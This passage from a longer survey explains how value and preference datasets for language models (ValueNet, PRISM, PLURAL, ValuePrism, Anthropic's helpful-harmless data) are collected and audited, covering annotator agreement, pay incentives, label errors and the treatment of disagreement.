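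Participants first learned the method through an unrelated example, so the researchers wouldn't steer their answers. They then talked freely with the model, labelled its replies with the values they noticed, and sorted the labels into groups. Finally, they met to decide which axes mattered most. The MIT participants all labelled the same short account of Thanksgiving, and their labels ranged from "factual" to "racially biased". Merging labels by name would have hidden a difference between the Indian and MIT participants. Both groups often wrote "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT participants mostly meant racial and cultural framing.

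CALMA is demanding for participants. Early on, some offered "summary" and "introduction" as labels, until the researchers improved the training. Group discussions can also silence people with less power. The researchers did not train a model on the resulting axes in the pilot, so its benefit for now is a better description of what two small groups wanted. A village could combine the two methods by using Axies to draw a first list of values from hundreds of written comments, then holding a meeting of residents to correct it.

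### Gathering situations to judge

Qiu and colleagues took the scenarios for ValueNet from an existing collection of everyday social situations. They searched it for keywords from Schwartz's definitions of values, associated words, and words with similar embeddings in a language model. This takes little effort, but it misses situations where a value is at stake but nobody names it. For example, a search for "tradition" and related words could easily miss "My grandfather grazed sheep up there."

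In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues started from 1.3 million situations that people had typed into Delphi, an online demonstration of a system that makes moral judgements. They filtered these down to 31,000 and reduced toxic and sexual content, which had been overrepresented, to 5 per cent. People testing a moral AI probably type different things from people who want advice, and filtering can only partly correct for this.

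Many questions people ask chatbots don't depend on values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, which describes Re3Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They used a language model to sort candidate questions into four categories and kept only one category. The questions in the table are invented.

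| Category | Example | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Facts or rules settle the answer | "How far from a house must a turbine stand?" | No |
| The position is fixed and only the expression remains | "Help me write a polite letter against the wind farm." | No |
| Values decide the judgement or the action | "Should I sign the petition if my brother works for the developer?" | Yes |
| Too little context to tell | "Is it worth it?" | No |

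The model's sorting had an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1. F1 combines the share of kept questions that belong in the category with the share of questions in the category that the model finds. If the two shares were equal, about 18 per cent of the kept questions would not belong. The category's boundary is also debatable in places. The legal distance between a house and a turbine is a fact, but lawmakers set it by weighing noise against energy, and a villager may ask about it because they think the law is wrong.

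Three more automatic filters kept questions that people plausibly ask, that language models answered differently when playing members of different cultures, and that involved a real trade-off between values. Participants then chose questions from this pool and could answer only those they rated at least 4 on each of importance in their culture, distinctiveness and realism. This is a sensible way to find revealing questions, but because it selects for disagreement, Re3Culture is unsuitable for estimating how often cultures disagree about ordinary questions.

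### Four ways to collect judgements

Crowd workers labelled scenarios for ValueNet. People compared chatbot replies for Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset and for PRISM, a more international collection. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) converted survey answers into preference pairs. Sorensen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the values for ValuePrism and asked people to check them.

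| Route | Example | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled scenarios | ValueNet | 21,374 scenarios | Labels don't show what the annotators themselves care about |
| Human preference pairs | PRISM | About 1,500 participants | Choices mix values with accuracy and style |
| Converted survey answers | PLURAL | About 500,000 triplets | A language model invents the situations |
| Model-generated values | ValuePrism | 218,000 values, rights and duties | People approve suggestions instead of stating their own values |

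ValueNet labels are easy to interpret because each concerns one named value. But an annotator who says that reporting a noisy turbine serves conformity may not care about conformity at all. The dataset is therefore useful for teaching a model to recognise values, but it contains little information about how people rank them.

Preference pairs come closer to what people want. Anthropic's crowd workers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some chats they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Auditors later found errors in these data. Soni and colleagues make the more basic objection that researchers choose criteria like helpfulness and harmlessness, so annotators have no way to say that something else matters more.

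The PRISM team recruited participants from 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that more than 40 per cent came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Nine came from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. The sample can show that people differ, but one participant is too few to learn what Brazilians value.

Even when the people are suitable, their preferences may have little to do with values. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for their choices in PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent factual accuracy. The share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the two replies' values grew further apart. It was 5.7 per cent for the quarter of pairs with the most similar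 values, then 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 per cent for the quarters with increasingly different values. Schwartz says people are often unaware of their values, so some may have been influenced by values they didn't mention. Still, a developer who treats every PRISM choice as an expression of values would be wrong much of the time.

The replies people can choose from also limit what a dataset records about their values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the replies of 21 language models, and finds much more variety among the people. If both replies recommend compromise over the wind farm, a villager who wants to reject it outright can't express this by choosing one. The paper also finds that prompting a model to write deliberately contrasting replies makes it much easier to learn how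 people's preferences differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also released a preference dataset called Community Alignment.

For each question, participants in Re3Culture picked the relevant values, ranked them, and wrote the answer they thought right. Recording the values preserves differences that the answers alone would not show. For example, a Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, one for the sake of accuracy and the other for public safety and social order. An AI judge rated 95.3 per cent of answers consistent with the stated values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell only to 84.5 per cent, so the order of the values often made little difference to the answer, or at least to the judge's rating.

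### Turning survey answers into preference pairs

Survey organisations have already asked representative samples of people about their values, and repeating this work would be expensive for an AI developer. Agarwal and colleagues used the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Survey answers are difficult to use as training data because they are multiple-choice, and chatbots learn from conversations.

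Two researchers first sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions separately, looking for beliefs about how people ought to act. They excluded perceptions of the world (whether elections are fair) and personal practices (how often someone attends religious services). Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65. The team kept the 35 groups that either researcher had marked as suitable and added six more after discussion.

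The released dataset covers 20 countries, with 100 people sampled in each to match the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and question group, a language model received the person's demographic details, the questions and the answers, and wrote five triplets. Each triplet contains a request for advice, a reply the person should prefer and a reply they should not. Another prompt expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. The paper reports roughly 500,000 triplets, but 2,000 people with 41 question groups each and five triplets per group make 410,000.

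In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply advises against it. Survey respondents were not asked about this situation, so their answers would not show that a person who disapproves of unofficial strikes in general might well join one after two accidents.

Yao and colleagues found evidence that this gap can be wide. Their participants filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values and also ranked values for specific questions. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would put first in a specific situation about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Part of the shortfall may come from the language model that translated participants' own value names into Schwartz's ten. The survey behind PLURAL also has more specific questions, such as those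 about bribery, which should transfer better. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a PLURAL triplet as a person's own judgement about the situation in it.

*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues) built 56,152 samples from the World Values Survey, keeping only respondents whose values were consistent with those of people with the same demographic profile. This gives a cleaner training signal but leaves out people whose values differ from those of others in their demographic group. PLURAL uses similar material but includes these people.

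### How well PLURAL works

Before using their data for training, Agarwal and colleagues read 50 triplets and found that 98 per cent matched the survey answers. Some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. As a further check, they trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time when given the original answers and 78.0 per cent when given the triplets, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The spread of respondents within each country also stayed close to the original.

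The classifier result is a little hard to interpret because the model that wrote the triplets had the respondents' demographic details. Comparing preferred with rejected replies was meant to cancel out local detail common to both, but it might not cancel out a model's stereotypes about whom a Zimbabwean would agree with. Another experiment compared training data for India generated from invented personas with the same amount of PLURAL data. The persona data reduced the trained model's error by 7.0 per cent, while the survey-based PLURAL data reduced it by 18.1 per cent, so the real answers do seem to add something.

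Researchers tested the PLURAL dataset by training a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for each of five countries. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7. The error was the distance between these scores and the country's profile in GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores cultures on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Simply telling the model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3 per cent. For India, the error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94, which is still almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

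Other tests gave smaller effects. Two Qwen models improved by 6 to 7 per cent for Brazil, with the training settings unchanged. The trained models moved closer to their countries on seven of the nine dimensions, barely changed on gender egalitarianism, and got worse on humane orientation. A check on one trained model found no loss of general knowledge.

The researchers then asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. People chose the PLURAL model over the untrained one with a probability of 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. The probability in Brazil was 0.58, which chance could explain. People also chose PLURAL over a model trained on Community Alignment in India (0.62), but not clearly in Brazil (0.52), even though Community Alignment had more training examples for both countries. These figures come from 36 dilemmas on which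 the two models' scores differed most, so PLURAL's advantage on a typical question is probably smaller.

The most important result, however, is that the five trained models differed from one another much less than the five countries did. The countries' real profiles were on average 0.494 points apart, and the models' only 0.089, or 18 per cent as much. The Indian and Japanese models, for example, ended up far more alike than India and Japan are. Some of the improvement may therefore be a shift away from the original model's defaults that all five models shared. Training on the preferred replies without the rejected ones raised the 18 per cent to 30, which suggests that the training method causes part of this similarity.

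PLURAL also includes views that many developers would not want a chatbot to promote. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the language model wrote persuasive advice supporting that view. Agarwal and colleagues left these views in on purpose, so developers who train on the data have to decide how to handle them.

### Values that a model writes and people check

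To build ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties relevant to each of 31,000 situations, and to label each one as supporting or opposing the action. If the situation is lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. ValuePrism therefore captures conflicts between values more directly than ValueNet, which labels one value at a time.

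People checked a tenth of the GPT-4-generated dataset. All three annotators rated 91 per cent of the values, rights and duties as good, and 87 per cent of the stances as correct. When invited to add anything missing, annotators made suggestions only 0.35 per cent of the time. This could mean that GPT-4 missed very little, or that annotators overlooked gaps, since thinking of a new item takes more effort than approving one with a click, and a fluent list makes omissions harder to notice. A better test would have people write their own lists before seeing the model's.

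The researchers asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with 683 of the items, to find out whose values GPT-4 had written. They found no significant differences between groups. This does not establish that the groups agree, because the study may have missed differences, and all the participants lived in the United States. People who agree that a value is relevant can also disagree about how much weight it deserves, as when two villagers both accept that landscape and cheap electricity matter but vote in opposite ways.

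### Test questions and pay

Some crowd workers click through tasks without reading them. Dataset builders catch them with test questions that have known answers and look like the rest of the task. Qiu and colleagues showed each worker three worked examples, then required a correct answer to a practice question. Two of the next ten questions were hidden tests, drawn from 100 scenarios on which two PhD students had agreed. Of the 681 workers, 443 passed.

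A person who clicks at random among three possible answers gets both test questions right only one time in nine. But the tests can also remove careful people who disagree with the students. If passing requires matching the students on both questions, a worker who would agree with them on 90 per cent of all scenarios passes 81 per cent of the time, while an equally careful worker who would agree on 70 per cent passes only 49 per cent. The remaining workers then agree with one another, and with the students, more than the public does.

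Tests that don't depend on a worker's views are better for value data than tests that do, and Liscio and colleagues mostly used the first kind. They showed workers the same value twice and asked whether the two were distinguishable. They also planted opinions such as "Safety comes above all", which anyone paying attention would label "safety". Because labelling is partly subjective, they allowed one mistake on the planted opinions. Of the 115 people who finished, 72 met the standard.

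Pay affects the answers too. The Axies workers received a flat £5.60 for a task that the researchers expected to take 45 minutes and that took 32 on average. A flat fee rewards speed, since a person who finishes in 20 minutes earns £16.80 an hour. The researchers paid the 107 people who spent at least 20 minutes or passed more than half of the tests, and applied a stricter standard only when choosing whose work to analyse. Separating the two decisions is a good idea, because workers have a reason to give conventional answers if they fear losing their pay over unusual ones.

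A bonus for agreement would give workers a reason to hide sincere disagreement. Suppose a worker gets the bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, and expects 70 per cent of colleagues to label an opinion "landscape preservation". If the worker thinks it expresses tradition, an honest answer earns the bonus at most 30 per cent of the time, while "landscape preservation" earns it 70 per cent of the time. Agreement, as measured by kappa, would rise while the data got worse. Such a bonus can work for labelling photographs of cats, because looking carefully is the most likely way to match a colleague.

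### When builders assess their own work

Nearly all the evidence about these datasets comes from the people who made them. They are the best source on what they did, such as whom they recruited and how many workers they excluded. But they have an interest in the dataset being judged good, and they also choose the tests, comparisons and examples used to judge it. For instance, the two policy raters in the Axies trial had already done a similar exercise for an earlier version of the study.

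The results that went against the dataset builders' interests deserve the most trust. Liscio and colleagues had no reason to exaggerate how poorly workers agreed, and Agarwal and colleagues had no reason to exaggerate how similar their country models became. Researchers' criticism of other people's datasets needs the same care as their praise for their own. Yao and colleagues' analysis of PRISM is informative, but they were presenting a dataset designed to avoid the weakness they found. Ideally, someone with no dataset to promote would repeat the analysis.

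### Recording who judged

The annotator field needs demographic details as well as a name or number. Yao and colleagues estimated that value profiles differed by an average distance of 0.31 between demographic groups within a culture, compared with 0.35 between cultures. A record that gave only the annotator's country would leave out almost as much variation as it included. Age, gender, region and ethnicity all helped explain differences in the study's data.

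Records should also specify whose view the annotator was giving. Participants in Re3Culture answered once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers differed. One Japanese evaluator of PLURAL wrote that Japanese society prizes harmony and unity, but that they personally valued individual expression more. If a dataset builder asks villagers whether landscape preservation matters "here", some may answer for the village and others for themselves, and the disagreement will look like error.

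Synthetic data need extra fields. A PLURAL triplet draws on a person's survey answers from between 2017 and 2022 and a situation that a language model wrote years later, using a prompt that instructed it to take sides. One date and one annotator ID can't capture all of this, so the builder should record the survey round, the model and the prompt version separately.

Developers can publish a value dataset without identifying the people who labelled it. Sorensen and colleagues replaced crowd workers' account numbers with scrambled codes so that nobody could trace a label back to a person. If each person keeps the same code throughout, a developer can still link that person's answers to a repeated question.

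## What audits of preference datasets have found

An audit is a systematic inspection of a dataset for errors, gaps and the values it carries. Most of the audits below examine Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which is public and widely used. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 109,200 downloads of the dataset and more than 156 models trained or fine-tuned on it.

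### The steps of an audit

A full audit has six steps, although few audits include all of them.

1. Draw a random sample of records, so that shares in the sample estimate shares in the whole dataset.
2. Fix a taxonomy, which is a list of values or kinds of fault with a definition for each.
3. Have several people relabel the same records independently.
4. Measure how far they agree beyond chance.
5. Extend the result to the remaining records, either by training a classifier on the new labels or by computing a score that ranks records by how suspicious they look.
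6. Put a random control sample through the same final check.

Audits that use a score to flag mislabeled preference pairs can easily leave out the control sample, a set of randomly chosen pairs checked by the same reviewer. Suppose a score flags 100 pairs and the reviewer decides that 40 have the wrong label. If the reviewer would also reject 35 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the score is only slightly better than random selection at finding errors, and the 40 rejections mostly reflect a strict reviewer or a poor dataset.

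### Which values the records express

Obi and colleagues built their taxonomy by searching nine journals in philosophy and related fields for the phrase "human value", assigning each paper a value according to its theme, and merging these values into seven groups. Five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 records from the Anthropic dataset. Beforehand, all five had independently labelled the same 200 records, with an agreement of 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. This is high for value labels, probably because the five had already held several rounds of discussion and practice.

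They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80 per cent of the labelled records to predict each record's value. It was about 80 per cent accurate on the rest. The table gives each value's share of the hand-labelled records and the classifier's F1 score for that value.

| Value | Meaning | Share of records | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Getting information for immediate use | 37.0% | 0.83 |
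| Wisdom and knowledge | Learning for deeper understanding | 30.8% | 0.82 |
| Duty and accountability | Obligations to society and at work | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| Civility and tolerance | Character and attitude towards others | 7.6% | 0.81 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Compassion and emotional support | 6.1% | 0.63 |
| Well-being and peace | Physical, mental and spiritual thriving | 5.9% | 0.65 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | Respect for the rights of people and animals | 3.1% | 0.88 |

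The researchers then ran the classifier on the whole Anthropic dataset, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons (questions and answers) and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM (instructions and responses). People checked 500 of the classifier's outputs and found 84 per cent of them correct.

| Value | Anthropic, chosen | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
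| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The ranking is clear enough, but the smallest shares are unreliable. The WebGPT figure for justice is about 8 of 19,578 records. If the classifier wrongly gave this label to one record in a thousand, it would produce about 20 false cases. In the Anthropic dataset, the classifier's share for justice is also little more than half the share in the hand-labelled sample. Because all the hand labels came from the Anthropic dataset, the figures for the other two datasets depend on how well the classifier works on different material.

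The taxonomy also partly explains why these two values dominate. Schwartz's ten values include neither information seeking nor wisdom, so an auditor who used his list might have marked most of these records as irrelevant to values. The two values are also hard to distinguish. Obi and colleagues count a question about where to get a flu vaccination as information seeking, but a question about which military branch has the most personnel as wisdom and knowledge.

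The labels in this audit show which value a response concerns, but not whether the response upholds it. For example, when a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the chosen response suggested redefining the word "woman" and calling women "Wombo". The researchers labeled this response as civility and tolerance, while noting that it was unethical. A dataset with many records about justice could therefore still teach a model to be unjust.

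Chosen and rejected responses have almost identical profiles, although a reward model learns from the difference between them. The profiles are similar partly because each pair shares the same conversation up to the final response. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) per record, so in longer conversations it may not have reached that response. The audit provides good evidence about what people and chatbots discussed in these datasets, but little about which values the annotators rewarded.

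A scarcity of examples about justice isn't necessarily a fault. In The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025), Ike Obi, the lead researcher, says the companies may no longer use these versions of their datasets, and argues that AI systems should reflect a balanced spectrum of collective values. But people ask chatbots about flights more often than about slavery, so giving each value an equal share of the examples would misrepresent what they ask. The paper argues more convincingly that a handful of examples can't cover the many situations in which justice matters. A developer who wants a model to handle such situations could collect more examples of them without balancing the whole dataset.

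### Why annotators' labels can't always be trusted

Yeh and colleagues checked whether the original labels in the Anthropic dataset were right. They drew 80 pairs at random from each half of the dataset, helpful and harmless, and three members of their laboratory relabelled all 160. For each pair, the relabellers chose one of four options (the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good, or both were bad) and wrote down their reasons.

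A majority of the three re-annotators preferred the response that the original annotators had rejected in 25 per cent of the 160 pairs, and called both responses bad in another 25 per cent. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of sampling error of about 7 percentage points either way. The re-annotators also often disagreed with one another (kappa = 0.46).

The researchers sorted the written reasons into six sources of unreliability. They calculated each source's share separately for pairs on which the three relabellers agreed poorly and pairs in which they agreed that both responses were bad.

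| Source of unreliability | Low-agreement pairs | "Both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistakes in the original label | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, too little context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% | 36% |

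People use different criteria when one wants a direct answer and another wants the chatbot to ask about their needs first. They use different thresholds when they judge the same quality but disagree about how much of it is enough. In one pair of responses that illustrates different thresholds, a user who has just moved to a new city asks how to meet people. The chosen response disclaims any expertise and offers to connect the user with a service, while the rejected one recounts sociological research about friendship and jobs. A strict annotator would call both useless, and a lenient one might think the chosen response is slightly better.

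The 2 per cent figure for plain mistakes covers only pairs on which the relabellers disagreed, so it isn't the error rate of the whole dataset. Careful people tend to agree when a label is obviously wrong, so most plain mistakes should be among the pairs where the majority preferred the rejected response. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for date ideas besides board games, and the chosen response keeps talking about board games. But they don't break down the pairs where the majority preferred the rejected response by source, so plain mistakes could make up anything from a very small share to about a quarter of the dataset.

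### The case for a "both are bad" option

In another pair, a user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses help with the plan. Such pairs are to be expected, since some of the crowd workers were trying to provoke harmful behaviour. But the original annotators had no way to reject both responses, so the dataset labels one piece of burglary advice as preferred and gives a reward model no signal that both are unacceptable.

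If annotators could label a pair "both are bad", a developer could remove the pair, or ask someone to write a better response and compare it with the other two. Yeh and colleagues also want a "both are good" option, and note that the new labels would require changes to reward models, which are normally designed for pairs with a winner and a loser.

The extra options wouldn't remove differences in thresholds, but they would make visible the differences that a forced choice hides. In the example about meeting people, the strict annotator would now press "both are bad" and the lenient one would still pick a winner. The options also make it easier to skip a hard comparison, so a developer should check whether some annotators use them far more than others.

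### Finding labels that contradict their neighbours

Relabelling 160 pairs by hand is feasible, but the Anthropic dataset's training set has 160,800. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find records that fit badly with similar records, then has a stronger model examine only those.

The method is named after the Shapley value, which divides credit among the members of a team by averaging what each member adds to every possible smaller team. Here the team is a set of similar records, shown to a language model as worked examples, and a record's contribution is how much it helps the model predict another record's label. Fifteen records can form 32,768 different groups, so the researchers calculate only the first term, the effect of each record on its own.

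1. Turn every prompt into a vector and find the 15 most similar prompts, its neighbours.
2. Show a language model the conversation with both responses in random order, and note the logarithm of the probability it gives to the response the human chose.
3. Do this again with one neighbour and its label shown first, and note the change. Repeat for each neighbour.
4. Average the 15 changes, then compare this average with the averages of the neighbours themselves, measured in standard deviations.
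5. Flag the records furthest from the median in either direction.
6. Pair each flagged record with the neighbour that lowered the probability of its label most, and ask a stronger model whether either label is the wrong way round.

Suppose a villager preferred a blunt recommendation about the wind farm, and the model assigns this label a probability of 0.60. After being shown a neighbouring record in which someone preferred a full account of the gains and losses, the model assigns it only 0.20. The label's log probability has changed by ln 0.20 − ln 0.60 = −1.10. If most neighbours have a similar effect, the villager's record ends up in the negative tail.

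Records in the negative tail look ordinary until the model is given their neighbours, so filters that examine records one at a time miss more than 99 per cent of them. In the positive tail, the model rates the recorded label as very implausible at first, and somewhat less so once it is given the neighbours. About 35 per cent of the records in each tail were faulty, compared with 11 per cent in the middle.

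Song and colleagues compared the shortcut with a fuller estimate of the Shapley value on HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded responses, and found an average rank correlation of 0.66. Two independent halves of the fuller estimate correlated at only 0.73, so 0.66 is close to the highest agreement the comparison could have shown. The shortcut needs 16 model runs per record instead of 301.

An audit of the Anthropic training data flagged about 8,500 records. The stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed a contradiction in 41 per cent of the resulting pairs. It identified the flagged record as faulty, alone or together with its neighbour, in 32.4 per cent of all pairs, compared with 14.9 per cent for randomly chosen records. The faults ranged from evasive answers to labels that ranked a harmful instruction above a safe refusal.

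Flagging therefore roughly doubles the chance of finding a fault, which is useful if checking is expensive, but it is a poor way to certify the rest of the dataset. If 14.9 per cent of all 160,800 records are faulty by the same standard, the dataset has about 24,000 faulty records, and flagging caught only 2,750 of them, or about one in nine.

All these counts depend on the judge. The training audit used one model, Gemini, and no new human labels. For the dataset's test set, the researchers flagged 450 pairs and had three judges from different companies check them. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but at least two judges agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. If the same proportions held in the training data, the count of flawed records there would fall from the 3,873 that Gemini confirmed to about 2,400 with at least two judges agreeing and about 800 with all three.

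Even unanimous judges could be wrong about values. When judges disagree, both may have recorded their preferences correctly, as when one villager wants a blunt recommendation and a neighbour wants a full account. Song and colleagues protect records with unusual prompts from deletion, but not records that express an unusual opinion about a common subject.

The method is more reliable for factual faults, which can be checked against a right answer. Among HelpSteer2 responses with the top grade, it flagged 70 suspicious pairs. The judge confirmed 18 of them, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control. The faults included invented citations and wrong calendar dates.

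### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels aren't preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. The paper distinguishes four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something.
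- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot, so it depends on what the question brings to mind.
- A measurement artefact comes from a misread task or a misused scale.
- A genuine preference should stay much the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

One audit of PRISM found 44 cases in which a person gave the identical response from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another.

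These cases don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on a judgement about the content. If nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, every inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude more or less by definition.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it that they considered equivalent, which makes it possible to test how wording affects the ratings.

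| Subject of the two requests | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |

For the security question, more than a fifth of people changed their rating substantially, but the changes almost cancelled out, so the average barely moved. That would be a problem for a developer who wants to personalise a model, but not for one who needs only the average. For the reactor question, the wording changed the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove this effect. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is typical, and a reader might dispute whether the reactor requests are equivalent.

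### When removing annotators changes the majority

In the paper, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated content 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the dataset towards permissive judgements.

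This conclusion depends on how they measure inconsistency. They group requests by theme, such as privacy, and divide the variance of a person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference, which they read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm. The measure would score someone who rates five privacy requests all at 90 as more consistent than someone who rates them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, even though the first person may not be reading closely and the second may be drawing careful distinctions.

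The 18.6 per cent also lacks a suitable control. In a simulation in the appendix, using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. Since both halves produced flips, some may result from using fewer annotators on requests where opinion was nearly even. Removing the same number of annotators at random would show how many flips to expect from the smaller group alone.

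Despite these doubts, the practical advice still holds. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, which raises the cost by about the same percentage. A reliable estimate of one annotator's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. Developers can't screen for consistency in advance instead, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent annotators were. Repeats also don't show whether annotators interpret a question the same way, since someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and someone who takes it to mean "comforting" can both be perfectly consistent.

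### Whether stress changes what annotators prefer

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another reason a person's labels might change. Annotators who work under strain for long periods may come to prefer responses that immediately validate the user's feelings and postpone practical advice. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no results. There is evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, but much less evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

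Such a shift, if it exists, would matter because it would recur in every conversation about distress, always in the same direction, though its effect on any one pair of responses would be small. Suppose 20 per cent of labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. The validating response's overall share then rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 points. If the split would otherwise be even, the score gap rises from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12.

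Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200, and the correlation within each team is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent people. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for preference data.

A direct test would follow annotators over time and check whether their preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing material. That requires records of who labelled what, when and after which other tasks, and companies rarely release them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore also propose an indirect test of public models. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measures features such as how early a response acknowledges the user's feelings. Their planned pilot would compare three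 training stages of one open model. It could show that the features are measurable and change during training, but not whether tired or distressed annotators caused the change, because the training data also differ between stages. An experiment that assigned annotators to different workloads would be more informative.

### Whether disagreement is noise or information

Many researchers think it is a mistake for auditors to remove the disagreement they find between annotators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite several of them. Plank argued that variation in human labels is often informative. Davani and colleagues found that models which preserve individual annotators' perspectives can do better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes. Sap and colleagues showed that people's beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic.

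The relabelling by Yeh and colleagues supports this view. In the low-agreement pairs, 94 per cent of the unreliability came from subjective questions or from different criteria or thresholds, so deleting these pairs as errors would mostly remove differences in what people want. "Repairing" labels can be worse than deleting them. In the village where 70 of 100 people prefer response A, an auditor who flips half of the 30 dissenting labels raises the score gap from 0.85 to 1.73, which makes the village look far more united than it is.

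Ghafouri and colleagues reply that disagreement is informative only if people actually have preferences. Modelling each annotator's taste is pointless if the annotator would answer differently tomorrow. This is a good objection to treating all disagreement as meaningful, but it gives no reason to remove disagreement that persists when annotators are asked again. The two positions are compatible if the auditor has more evidence than one label from each person.

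| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree, and each repeats their own answer | Different values, or different readings of the question | Keep the labels, record who gave them, and ask what people meant |
| A person's answers vary on content with nothing at stake | No preference | Leave out or give less weight |
| Answers change with the wording | A preference constructed on the spot | Ask again in several wordings |
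| Independent relabellers all reject the original label | Probably a mistake | Ask the original annotator if possible, and keep the old label beside the new one |

Most existing preference datasets lack the repeated items that this requires. Until developers collect them, it is safer to mark suspicious records than to delete them, because deletion can change the values the dataset represents. If the consistent annotators in PluriHarms really are stricter about harm, keeping only consistent annotators would also make the dataset stricter, and someone should decide whether that is wanted.

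### Whether a flaw reaches the trained model

These audits cannot establish from the labels alone that a flaw changes how a trained model behaves. A wrong label may have little effect because many correct ones outweigh it. Song and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a model on the uncleaned Anthropic data. The model ranked the two responses as the annotator had on about 71 per cent of clean records, but on only 41 per cent of the confirmed contradictions, even though these contradictions were in its training data. It had evidently learned the opposite preference from the rest of the dataset.

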